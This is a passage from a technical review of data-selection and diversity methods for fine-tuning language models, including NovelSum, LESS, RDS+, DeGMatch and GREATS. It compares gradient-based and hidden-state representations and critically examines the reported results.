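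The rank weights matter most. Without them, the LLaMA correlation fell to 0.55, whereas it was still 0.91 without the density factor. Plain cosine distance, which uses neither, had a correlation of 0.76, so density weighting made the plain average worse and helped only when combined with the rank weights.

Some of NovelSum's advantage comes from the copied datasets. Cosine distance was 0.634 both for 10,000 random examples and for 100 examples copied 100 times, although performance fell from 1.20 to −1.35. NovelSum fell from 0.675 to 0.461. These published values are below 1, so Yang and colleagues must have rescaled the sum. NovelSum also did better on nine kinds of dataset with no deliberate copying. On the average results for these, its Spearman correlation with performance works out at 0.98 on LLaMA and 0.95 on Qwen, compared with 0.63 and 0.80 for cosine distance. Four of the nine are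 single-source datasets, which may also differ in quality.

The comparison includes no gradient measure, because Yang and colleagues computed even the log determinant on hidden states. The log determinant's correlation is also hard to interpret, because datasets with duplicate examples receive infinite scores. A Pearson correlation can't include infinite values, so the calculation must leave those datasets out or replace their scores.

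The Vendi result on Qwen is doubtful as well. K-Center-Greedy's datasets scored higher than Repr Filter's on cosine distance, nearest-neighbour distance and cluster inertia, but their Vendi scores were less than half as high. Some of the runs may contain a mistake. Yang and colleagues also used a variant of the Vendi score that gives more weight to rare directions, so their figures don't apply directly to the version in G-Vendi.

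### Metrics and the selection rules that resemble them

Yang and colleagues note that each metric tends to give high scores to datasets selected by a similar criterion. QDIT, which maximises facility location, had one of the top facility location scores in both runs. On Qwen, K-Center-Greedy produced the best model in that comparison but had a lower facility location score than 100 examples copied 100 times. This helps to explain facility location's correlation of 0.08.

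The distance metrics have the opposite bias. On LLaMA, cosine distance, nearest-neighbour distance, cluster inertia, the log determinant and the Vendi score all ranked Repr Filter second among the five main methods of selecting from the pool, but it produced the worst model. On Qwen, where Repr Filter produced the second-best model, NovelSum and cosine distance ranked the five methods in the same order. A metric's correlation therefore depends partly on which selection methods a study includes and how well they work on the model.

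A stronger test is to select data by the metric and see whether performance improves. NovelSelect does this by repeatedly adding the example with the highest novelty relative to those already chosen. Over three runs, LLaMA models fine-tuned on its selections averaged a 78.1% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.5% for random selection, and 6.47 on MT-bench, compared with 6.18. NovelSelect had the best result of any method on both benchmarks. This is encouraging because directly maximising another diversity metric, the Vendi score, lowered accuracy in the ImageNet study.

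But NovelSelect's datasets also had the highest cosine distance, cluster inertia, log determinant and Vendi score of any in the study. Those metrics would have predicted their good performance too, so the result doesn't show that NovelSum is the right objective.

### Changing the source of the vectors

In both runs, Yang and colleagues embedded each example with the base model that was being fine-tuned, averaging its final-layer hidden states over at most 256 tokens. They then recomputed NovelSum with embeddings from other models, keeping the datasets and performance scores the same.

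| Model trained | Correlation with LLaMA-3-8B's vectors | With LLaMA-2-7B's | With Qwen2.5-7B's | With BERT-base's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The trained model's own hidden states gave the highest correlation both times, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the shared representation. The advantage over other language models is small. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.90 on 25 independent datasets has a 95% interval from about 0.78 to 0.96, so it isn't clearly different from LLaMA-2-7B's 0.87. The older LLaMA also predicted Qwen's performance better than the newer LLaMA did.

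The design also favours the trained model's vectors, because the selection rules used that model's hidden states. K-Center-Greedy, for instance, chose examples for Qwen that were far apart in Qwen's own space, and that space will show those differences most clearly. Datasets selected with an encoder that none of the metrics use would give a fairer comparison.

BERT is also a weak representative of external encoders. It dates from 2018 and wasn't trained to place similar texts close together. Yang and colleagues say that modern language models trained specifically to produce embeddings might do better in practice. Their test therefore provides some support for using a language model's hidden states instead of BERT, but little evidence about how those hidden states compare with the best external encoders.

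### Separating the formula from the representation

The formula mattered more than the representation on LLaMA, where NovelSum on BERT's vectors reached 0.90 and the best older metric on LLaMA's own hidden states reached 0.86. On Qwen the representation mattered more. NovelSum on BERT's vectors reached 0.64, below the 0.76 for cluster inertia on Qwen's hidden states.

Studies that compare gradients with embeddings usually apply one formula to both, so their results hold only for that formula. The next table shows the main combinations of representation and formula. The log determinant figure for gradients has its sign reversed, so that a positive number always means more diverse data went with better performance.

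| Vectors | Log determinant | Vendi score | NovelSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Wang and colleagues: 0.85 | Jung and colleagues: 0.90 | No result |
| Trained model's hidden states | Wang and colleagues: not useful; Yang and colleagues: 0.68 | Yang and colleagues: 0.78 | Yang and colleagues: 0.97 |
| External encoder | Wang and colleagues: not useful | Jung and colleagues: 0.75 | Yang and colleagues: 0.90 |

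The three studies used different datasets, models and tests, so their figures can't be compared with each other. The figures from Jung and colleagues are for mathematics, and those from Yang and colleagues are for LLaMA. But the differences within each study are informative. Jung and colleagues found a correlation about 0.15 higher with gradients than with embeddings. Yang and colleagues found one 0.19 higher with NovelSum than with the Vendi score, using the same vectors.

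A better formula for embeddings might therefore close the gap that Jung and colleagues found between embedding and gradient measures, so their result doesn't prove that gradients are necessary. NovelSum might work even better on gradients, though. For example, its density factor may make up for hidden states that place different mathematics problems too close together, and gradients might separate those problems without it. Running several formulas on both kinds of vector, with the same datasets and trained models, would help settle this. The 300 subsets that Jung and colleagues built would be a good place to start, since Yang and colleagues tested only general instruction-following and caution that specific domains may behave differently.

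### The same vectors under 21 formulas

Su and colleagues compared 21 formulas on the same vectors, so any difference in the results comes from the formula. On the simulated vectors in their benchmark, EmbDivBench (October 2026), six formulas, including the log determinant, ordered the datasets almost perfectly on all three components of diversity, but none did on Wikipedia sentences. For datasets that differed in how far apart their categories were, the log determinant's correlation with the true order fell from 1.00 on the simulated vectors to 0.24 on the Wikipedia sentences.

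Graph Entropy, which links the examples into a graph before scoring them, averaged 0.88 over the three components on Wikipedia. Cluster inertia averaged 0.85, nearest-neighbour distance 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. All four did better than mean pairwise distance. Cluster inertia was also the best of the older metrics on Qwen, so it has done fairly well in two very different tests.

The benchmark does not include NovelSum, and it uses vectors from external encoders. Su and colleagues also trained no models on the data, so a good score shows that a formula detects variety but not that the variety is useful. They point out that studies like that of Yang and colleagues have the opposite problem, since a metric can predict performance because it captures something other than diversity. Some of NovelSum's success may likewise come from measuring how well a dataset represents the pool, because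 its density factor gives more weight to examples from crowded parts of the pool.

### Varying topics, tags or tokens

In *From Macro to Micro*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Li, Li and colleagues varied the diversity of instructions and responses separately. They collected 117,000 instructions and had one model, a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, write all the responses, which removed differences between teacher models. They then built series of datasets that ranged from low to high diversity in topics (clusters of embeddings), in tags that a language model assigned to each text, or in tokens (ignoring very common and very rare ones).

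They trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on each dataset and compared its answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means a tie. The table gives the fitted change in score from the least to the most diverse dataset in a series.

| What varied | Instructions, 10,000 examples | Responses, 10,000 examples | Instructions, 30,000 examples | Responses, 30,000 examples |
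|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 2.37 | 0.73 | 1.45 | 0.59 |
| Tags | 4.93 | 3.61 | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| Tokens | −5.45 | 5.35 | −1.80 | 10.06 |

More varied tokens helped in responses but hurt in instructions. Li and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning trains the model only on response tokens. If so, a metric that averages an instruction and its response into one vector could mix two opposite effects. The sizes of the changes are hard to compare, though, because each series covers only the range of diversity its method could reach.

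Length is a possible confounder, since average response length had a correlation of 0.73 with the score. Li and colleagues therefore built another series with responses of about 500 tokens each, and token diversity still helped. When they counted words instead of the model's own tokens, the benefit was no longer clear. This suggests that even a simple count can depend on how the model being trained divides text into tokens.

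The Llama 3.1 model that wrote the responses also judged the answers, so its verdicts may have been biased toward models that imitated it well. Li and colleagues report that its verdicts differed from those of GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's usual judge, in only 8% of cases.

Among the datasets of 10,000 examples, the score had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy of the response tokens and −0.44 with the average distance between response embeddings. The embeddings may have done worse than the token counts because of the formula applied to them. Average distance is the same kind of formula that did poorly in EmbDivBench, and Li and colleagues didn't test a stronger one on those embeddings.

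## Selecting for a known target: LESS and its rivals

G-Vendi, NovelSum and the log determinant suit a curator who doesn't know which tasks the model will be tested on. A curator with a particular task in mind can collect a few examples of it and look for training data close to them. This setting tests representations more directly, because each one yields a prediction about which data will help. If gradient similarity reflects what the model learns from fine-tuning, training on the candidates whose gradients are most similar to the target's should lower the loss on the target the most.

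### How LESS scores a candidate

LESS, which Xia and colleagues published in 2024, ranks candidates by their estimated influence on the target examples. The estimate needs the model's gradients during training, but those depend on the weights, which in turn depend on the data the curator selects. LESS gets around this circularity with a short practice run on random data:

1. Do the same LoRA warm-up training as in TAGCOS, on a random 5% of the pool, and save a checkpoint after each of the four passes. Xia and colleagues found that selection was worse without it.
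2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's Adam update and project it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute the ordinary gradients of the target examples, shorten them with the same projection, and average them within each subtask, such as one subject in MMLU.
4. Take the cosine between each candidate's update and each subtask's average gradient, multiply it by the average learning rate of that pass, and add up the results from the four checkpoints.
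5. Score each candidate by its highest total for any subtask, and keep the top 5%.

For one candidate z and one target example z′, the score is

influence(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′), Γ(wᵢ, z)),

where wᵢ are the weights at checkpoint i, ηᵢ is the learning rate and Γ is Adam's update.

### The Adam correction

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for past gradients and v for their squares. With its usual settings, and leaving out some small corrections, a new gradient g gives

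m′ = 0.9m + 0.1g, v′ = 0.999v + 0.001g², Γ = m′ / √v′.

The division changes which examples look similar. Suppose past gradients had a typical size of 10 on one weight and 1 on another, and that they cancelled out, leaving m at zero. A candidate has the gradient (10, 1) and the target has (0, 1). Their cosine is about 0.10, so the candidate looks nearly irrelevant. Dividing by the typical sizes changes the candidate's direction to (1, 1), which raises the cosine to 0.71.

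When Adam's momentum m is not zero, it adds the same term to every candidate's update, so two examples with unrelated gradients can have similar updates. Measuring diversity on Adam updates instead of gradients could therefore make a dataset look less varied than it is. TAGCOS, for example, clusters the updates.

Xia and colleagues tested the correction after warm-up training on the whole pool. Selecting with the Adam formula gave an average score of 50.5 on three benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for ordinary gradients and 46.0 for random selection. Ordinary gradients therefore gave most of the gain over random selection, and they did slightly better than the Adam formula on TydiQA. A cruder approximation that kept only the sign of each gradient entry averaged 47.8.

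### Results on three benchmarks

The pool held about 270,000 examples from four older instruction datasets and had no obvious training data for the target tasks. Xia and colleagues selected 5% of it for each benchmark, using 285 target examples for MMLU, 69 for BBH and only 9 for TydiQA. The results in each row below come from selecting data with the trained model's own gradients.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full dataset |
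|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, TydiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, TydiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B, TydiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
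| Mistral 7B, BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by between 0.6 and 3.7 points, and beat training on the full dataset in five. On MMLU, though, Llama 2 13B and Mistral scored highest without fine-tuning, so selection only reduced how much fine-tuning lowered their scores.

On Llama 2 7B, Xia and colleagues also tried replacing the gradients with the hidden state of each example's last token. This method did worse than random selection on all three tests, scoring 45.0 on MMLU, 46.8 on TydiQA and 36.7 on BBH.

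One example suggests why the two representations differ. For a question in Bengali with a passage containing the answer, selection by hidden states returned a Bengali example about detecting hate speech, while LESS returned an English example that also required finding an answer in a passage. The researchers chose to show this single case, but it fits the idea that gradients depend more on the task and less on the surface of the text.

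### Hidden states in a pool of 5.8 million

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their method, RDS+, uses the position-weighted average of hidden states, in which later tokens count for more because only they can reflect the whole text. They also changed the selection rule to round-robin, which goes through the target examples in turn and picks the most similar remaining candidate for each. They used this rule for LESS and the external encoders too, so the comparison isolates the effect of the representation fairly well.

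They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from 200,000 candidates and then from the 5.8 million candidates for the training data of Tülu 2, an openly documented instruction-tuned model. The table gives Llama 2 7B's average score over the seven tasks.

| Selection | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
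| GTR, external encoder | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2, external encoder | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The researchers did not run LESS on the large pool because it needs too much compute. The study therefore shows that hidden states remain useful in very large pools, but not that they beat gradients there. Of the two external encoders, NV-Embed-v2 did worse with the larger pool, although it topped a public ranking of encoders at the time, while the older GTR improved.

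In the small pool, about four fifths of RDS+'s lead over LESS came from one test, a set of 148 programming problems on which RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6. Without that test, RDS+ averages 48.9 and LESS 48.4. On the three tasks that Xia and colleagues had used, LESS was ahead, averaging 48.7 to RDS+'s 47.3. Each of these scores comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little.

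The choice of tasks thus explains part of the disagreement, but not why the earlier study found hidden states worse than random selection. The selection rule is a more likely cause, although the pools differed too. Better averaging of the hidden states isn't the main reason, because Ivison and colleagues still scored 45.4 on average, above LESS, when they used the last token alone.

With the larger pool, RDS+'s score rose from 20.9 to 33.9 on school-level mathematics and from 42.3 to 53.5 on AlpacaEval. These two tests account for about 85% of its total gain. This version of AlpacaEval doesn't correct for answer length, so longer training responses could have contributed to the increase there.

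Ivison and colleagues then used RDS+ to select one dataset of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. Training on it gave an average score of 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture and 47.5 for balanced random selection. RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every size tested, up to 2.5 million examples, and with 326,000 it roughly matched training on the whole pool. With Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool, it scored 76.1, compared with 74.7 for random selection.

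These results depend on choosing suitable target examples. When the team used questions from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, instead, the average on the Tülu 2 pool was still 50.4. On the Tülu 3 pool, the average fell to 67.3, more than seven points below random selection. The results also only partly support measuring similarity in the model being trained, since selecting data with hidden states from other language models worked about as well.

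### Separating the representation from the selection rule

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (February 2026) tried to resolve such disagreements by changing one part of the selection method at a time. Nayak and colleagues first compared LESS's gradients, RDS+ and the GTR encoder, all under round-robin selection. They then kept LESS's gradients and compared selection rules. Their main pool was the 200,000 candidates from Ivison and colleagues, which cleaning reduced to about 198,000.

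In the first experiment, they used round-robin to order the whole pool from nearest to farthest from the target and divided it into ten bands. They trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band and measured its loss on the target examples. If distance in a representation predicts how much an example helps training, the loss should rise steadily from the first band to the last.

Distance from the target predicted loss reliably only when it was measured with gradients. The correlations for RDS+ and GTR were weak or inconsistent, and the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss, as it did for RDS+ on BBH. The gradient result also held when the researchers split the nearest band into ten finer ones, and it held across four newer models.

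The comparison favors gradients, because LESS estimates the loss on the same examples used for the measurement. Accuracy on separate test questions is a harder check. Among the bands chosen with gradients, distance correlated strongly with accuracy on four of the five tasks, while the other two representations were less consistent. Yet on four of the five tasks, the nearest band chosen with the GTR encoder gave higher accuracy than the nearest band chosen with gradients, despite having a much higher loss.

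Loss and accuracy can diverge in this way because a model can word a correct answer differently from the reference and still have a high loss. Xia and colleagues also list this as a limitation of LESS.

RDS+, which uses the trained model's hidden states, and GTR, an external encoder, chose subsets that overlapped more with each other than with the subsets chosen using gradients. Both also selected longer examples than LESS did, which Nayak and colleagues suspect helped them at larger budgets. LESS therefore still favours short examples to some extent, even though it normalises the gradients.

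### How the answer changes with budget and pool

Nayak and colleagues next varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000. Gradients gave the lowest loss on the target examples at every size, and the best accuracy on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. RDS+ did best on GSM8K. Ivison and colleagues found the opposite order on BBH and GSM8K with nearly the same pool, the same model and the same rule, but their differences on those tests were less than a point and may have been due to chance.

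The advantage over random selection shrank as the budget grew. Random subsets usually lost at 500 examples but often matched targeted ones at 10,000. The best selection rule changed too:

| Rule, applied to LESS's gradients | How it chooses | Result on the main pool |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | Takes the candidates most similar to any target example | Worse than the other rules on three of five tasks |
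| Round-robin | Lets each target example take its nearest candidate in turn | Tends to be best at small budgets |
| Density-weighted neighbours | Takes neighbours of the targets but gives crowded ones less weight | Better at larger budgets |
| Unbalanced optimal transport | Spreads weight from the targets to candidates at the lowest total distance | Better at larger budgets |

The results changed again when the pool was 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer post-training dataset. Gradient distance still predicted the loss on the target, but RDS+ and GTR often matched or beat gradients on BBH, GSM8K and programming. Gradients were consistently better only on TydiQA. No selection rule was best across budgets. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B did better with no fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on any of the selected datasets, so some pools may contain nothing that improves a strong model on a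 given task.

Nayak and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for choosing data close to the target. They prove a bound of the form

test loss ≤ distance(subset, target examples) + distance(target examples, test set) + training loss + other terms.

The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Selecting nearer examples reduces the first term but can't reduce the second, which may be large when the target set is small, as with GSM8K's eight examples. It can also raise the training loss if the nearest examples are noisy or contradict each other.

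A second bound is meant to explain why random selection catches up as more examples are selected. Its main term shrinks as B^(−1/d), where B is the number of selected examples and d is the number of entries in each vector. With d = 8,192, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces this term by less than 0.04%, far too little to account for the change in the experiments. The proof also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum with steep sides, which is not true of a language model. The theory therefore gives a reason to match the target, but the evidence that random selection catches up comes from the experiments.

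### Why ranking by similarity produces near-duplicates

LESS scores each candidate without considering what it has already selected, so an exact copy of the best candidate gets the same score as the original. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this. Their formula adds up influences, so it predicts that a duplicate will help as much as the first copy did.

Suppose a curator wants to choose three examples for a target set with one arithmetic problem and one translation. The candidates are A1, A2 and A3, which are nearly identical arithmetic problems, B, which is a different kind of arithmetic problem, and C, which is a translation.

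| Candidate | Cosine with the arithmetic target | Cosine with the translation target |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The highest-similarity rule selects A1, A2 and A3. Averaging the two columns selects the same three. Round-robin selects A1, then C, then A2. This covers both targets, but it still selects A2, a near-copy of A1, instead of B.

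Ivison and colleagues ran into the first problem when they selected data for several tasks at once. Similarities to GSM8K were generally higher than similarities to AlpacaEval, so averaging the scores would fill the dataset with mathematics. Replacing the average with round-robin selection raised the mean result from 47.9 to 50.9 for RDS+ and from 44.9 to 48.0 for GTR. These gains are about as large as those from changing the representation.

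Round-robin selection maintains variety only across the target examples. With eight targets and a budget of 10,000, it picks 1,250 candidates for each target, and nothing prevents those 1,250 from repeating one another.

The density-weighted rule addresses this second problem by comparing candidates with their neighbours in the pool. Three exact copies would each get about a third of the weight of an isolated example at the same distance from the target. But the rule keeps the examples with the largest individual weights, so it may skip all three copies instead of keeping one.

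Its good results at larger budgets fit the idea that redundancy matters more as a subset grows. But optimal transport also did well at those budgets, even though it doesn't give less weight to crowded candidates, so the experiments don't show that removing near-duplicates caused the improvement.

### Directions that dominate the gradients

Even a good selection rule needs similarities that distinguish one target from another. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, found that gradient similarities often fail to do so for long reasoning traces, the worked solutions that reasoning models produce. Very different targets gave similar rankings of the candidates.

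A large shared component can cause this. For example, the gradients (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, but they are at right angles once the shared first entry is removed. A few directions can also dominate the differences between gradients. Across five sets of candidates for mathematics targets, 50 directions accounted for between 86.7% and 89.4% of the variation around the mean. Such concentration would also keep a G-Vendi score low.

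DeGMatch subtracts the mean candidate gradient and removes the 50 or so strongest directions before comparing candidates with the target. To check what those directions contain, the team tried to identify which of five targets had produced a given ranking of the candidates. They were right 56% of the time when the ranking used only the top 50 directions, and 71% of the time when it used everything else. Chance is 20%, so the strongest directions carry some information about the target, but less than the rest.

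Lee and colleagues then selected 10,000 of 93,000 mathematics traces to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math model. Each target had 50 reference examples. The rivals included GIST, a gradient-based method that Min and colleagues published in 2026, and TAROT, which uses optimal transport. The scores are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Selection | Average score | Training tokens per pass (millions) |
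|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.03 | 60.3 |
| LESS | 56.98 | 70.6 |
| TAROT | 57.11 | 74.7 |
| GIST | 57.98 | 86.1 |
| RDS+ | 58.19 | 85.2 |
| Longest traces | 58.73 | 142.3 |
| DeGMatch | 60.73 | 86.9 |

LESS scored about two points higher than random selection and GIST scored three points higher, but neither beat RDS+. Choosing the longest traces did better than all three. Length may explain part of the ranking, since the methods that chose more tokens generally scored higher. It doesn't explain DeGMatch's lead of 2.75 points over GIST, because the two used almost the same number of tokens.

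Gradients account for only part of DeGMatch's lead, because it first uses an external encoder to find the 30,000 problems most similar to the targets and computes gradients only for those. Its final step takes the highest-scoring candidates without comparing them with each other, so it can select near-duplicates.

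## Interactions between examples: influence measured on groups of synthetic data

Methods such as LESS score each candidate separately. Jiao and Xiong tested how much this matters by training models on whole groups of examples and measuring what the models learned from each group. They used synthetic data, which often comes from a few prompts or source texts. In samples of 1,000, synthetic texts varied less than web texts, both in wording and in their individual effects on the model.

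### The value of a second copy

A group's score is the change in the model's loss on a fixed reference set when it trains on the group:

group score = loss after training on the group − loss before.

A more negative score means a more useful group. An example's individual score is the score of a group that contains only that example.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and its reference loss is ½(w − 1)². Training on one example moves w to 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.18, a gain of 0.32. If the model trains on two copies and adds up their gradients, w moves to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.02. The second copy therefore adds only 0.16, half as much as the first. The total gain is 0.48, less than the 0.64 obtained by adding the two individual gains.

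The first-order approximation misses this because it assumes that the loss keeps falling at its initial rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GREATS*, add the next term of the expansion. From each candidate's first-order value they subtract

η² gᵀ H Σ gⱼ,

where g is the candidate's gradient, the sum runs over the gradients already chosen, and H is the Hessian, which measures how quickly the slope of the reference loss changes. In the example, each copy has a first-order value of 0.4 and the second copy's penalty is 0.16, which leaves 0.24. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, use a similar expansion that also corrects for the curvature along the candidate's own step. That correction is 0.08 here, and it brings the value to the true 0.16.

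Heo and colleagues also work out when two examples are redundant. For a simple two-class classifier, the interaction between two examples is the product of their prediction errors times the similarity of their inputs. Similar inputs with the same label are redundant, while similar inputs with different labels help more together than the sum of their separate effects. A Vendi score on gradients would treat both pairs as near-duplicates because it ignores sign.

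On six combinations of dataset and small model, estimates that included the interaction term predicted the effect of removing a group much better than the sum of individual influences did. Heo and colleagues then used the term to select instruction data for Llama 3.1 8B. Their method beat earlier influence and similarity methods on five of seven tasks, in a setting where standard influence selection did worse than random selection.

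### Averages instead of sums

Jiao and Xiong score a group by taking one training step with its mean gradient, then compare that score with the average of the members' individual scores. Two copies move w to 0.4, just as one copy does, so the group score and the average are both −0.32. The comparison therefore can't detect exact duplicates, even though each copy takes a place that a more useful example could fill.

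A gap appears when the examples differ. Suppose the second example moves w to −0.4 instead. Its individual score is +0.48, so the average for the pair is +0.08. Trained on together, the two cancel, w stays at 0 and the group score is 0. Jiao and Xiong prove that for a group of n examples with mean gradient ḡ, the gap is at most

(βη² / 2) · (1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²,

where β is the largest curvature of the reference loss. For the two opposed examples the bound is 0.08, which is exactly the gap.

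The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments use AdamW. If AdamW starts with no gradient history, its first step moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of the gradient. Two examples with gradients of 3 and −1 on some weight would then produce equal and opposite steps, which average to zero, while their mean gradient of 1 would produce a full step. The gap could exceed the bound, so the experiments have to test whether the spread of gradients predicts it.

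### Groups matched on their individual scores

Jiao and Xiong ran the same experiment in two settings. In the first, they continued pre-training a model with 400 million weights on synthetic rewrites of web text. In the second, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct.

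In each setting they used an external encoder to divide the data into 20 semantic clusters, then drew each group from 1 to 20 of those clusters. They chose the members so that every group had nearly the same average individual score. In pre-training, for example, all the averages lay between about −0.0069 and −0.0066. They made 1,000 groups at the smaller of two group sizes and 500 at the larger.

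The group scores covered a much wider range than the averages did. Groups that looked equally useful one example at a time therefore had clearly different effects when the model trained on them together.

Next, they selected groups in three ways (at random, by average individual score, and by group score) and trained a model on each selection. The table gives the average accuracy over eight benchmarks for pre-training and six for reinforcement learning. The pre-training averages come from the published results for each benchmark.

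| Setting | Examples per group | No further training | Random | Individual scores | Group scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5,120 | 29.65 | 30.86 | 31.20 | 31.99 |
| Pre-training | 10,240 | 29.65 | 30.82 | 30.54 | 31.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | 128 | 32.88 | 34.21 | 33.53 | 35.22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 512 | 32.88 | 33.96 | 34.16 | 35.15 |

Selection by group score did best in every row, but the differences are small and Jiao and Xiong give no error bars. Selection by individual score should work about as well as random selection, because all the groups had nearly the same individual score. These two methods differ by as much as 0.68 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Group selection beats random selection by 1.0 to 1.2 points in three rows and by only 0.18 in the other.

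The selection rule may also have added noise. It divides each score by 0.5, adds a random number with a standard deviation of about 1.3, and keeps the groups with the best totals. The individual scores differ by less than 0.001, so unless Jiao and Xiong rescaled them first, the selection was almost entirely random.

Because the groups were matched, the experiment also can't show how well individual scores work in an ordinary pool, where they vary. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested that case on simple linear classifiers in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They removed groups of up to a quarter of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual effects with the summed individual influences. The sums were often far from the true effects but ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. They also show that the sums need not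 rank groups well in general. For language-model pre-training, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* that selection by individual influence and selection by group influence diverged after only about a hundred examples. Xiong is the senior author of that paper as well.

### Where the gains came from

Most of the gain in each setting came from one or two benchmarks. With groups of 128, about 80% of the lead over random selection came from MBPP and MBPP+, two overlapping sets of programming problems. MBPP+ has 378 problems, so each score on it has a sampling error of about 2.5 points.

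Jiao and Xiong report that the gains in pre-training were concentrated in tasks where the model writes its answer freely. On these tasks, group selection with the smaller groups improved on the starting model by 16.9%, compared with 6.3% for individual scores and 4.7% for random selection. About 70% of that improvement came from SQuAD, a reading test, where accuracy rose from 7.47 to 16.19. Over the other benchmarks, group selection averaged 34.24 and individual selection 34.19. With the larger groups, both methods scored 9.65 on SQuAD.

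Each reference set had only 128 examples, and a different set could rank the groups differently. For reinforcement learning, the reference set came from GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. With groups of 128, choosing data that lowered the loss on these questions did not improve the score on GPQA. The model trained on the group selection scored 26.43, and the model trained on the random selection scored 26.54.

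The scores also reflect a single step, whereas the pre-training runs took 400 steps at a peak learning rate 150 times as high. Both models are also small, and some evidence suggests that the benefit shrinks as models get larger. Yu and colleagues compared a method that accounts for interactions with an earlier one that scores each example alone. The method that accounts for interactions had a 5.6% higher average score with a model of 412 million weights, but only a 1.3% higher one with a model of 1.4 billion.

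### GREATS on repeated paraphrases

Jiao and Xiong also tested practical selection methods on data with a controlled amount of repetition. They built pools of 716,800 sequences in which each web document appeared as 1, 10 or 50 paraphrases, and trained the 400-million-weight model on about a seventh of each pool.

GradSim ranks sequences by the cosine between each sequence's gradient and the gradient of the reference set. GREATS scores each sequence by the inner product of its gradient with the same reference gradient, minus a penalty for similarity to the sequences already chosen. GREATS was designed to choose from each batch during training, but here it chose all the data before training, using the starting model's gradients. GMRel, based on the method of Yu and colleagues, trains a small encoder to predict each sequence's influence and lowers the scores of sequences similar to those already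 chosen.

| Selection | 1 paraphrase per document | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.38 | 29.58 | 28.10 |
| GradSim | 28.92 | 28.04 | 26.99 |
| GMRel | 31.36 | 30.40 | 27.67 |
| GREATS | 31.87 | 30.27 | 27.90 |

GREATS beat GradSim in every pool, which suggests that penalising redundancy helps. Jiao and Xiong say that the two methods differ only in their selection rule, but GREATS also gives more weight to long gradients because it uses inner products instead of cosines.

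Jiao and Xiong conclude that accounting for interactions matters more as training data becomes more synthetic, but these averages show the opposite trend. GREATS's lead over random selection falls from 1.49 points to 0.69 and then to −0.20 as the data becomes more synthetic. With 50 paraphrases, all four models did worse than the starting model, which averaged 29.65. Tripling the weight that GMRel gives to similarity improved its result in that setting by 4.7%, so stronger penalties may be needed when data is very repetitive. SQuAD again dominates the averages, and without it random selection beats both GREATS and GMRel with 1 and with 10 paraphrases.

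GREATS has also worked in fine-tuning. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) reports a four-task average of 54.58 for Llama 3.1 8B with GREATS, compared with 54.20 for training on everything and 52.55 for random selection. When 20% of the responses were corrupted, GREATS scored 52.70 and training on everything scored 51.10. Only 9.8% of the examples GREATS selected were corrupted, so its benefit may come more from comparing candidates with trusted data than from penalizing redundancy.

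### Gradient diversity as a diagnostic

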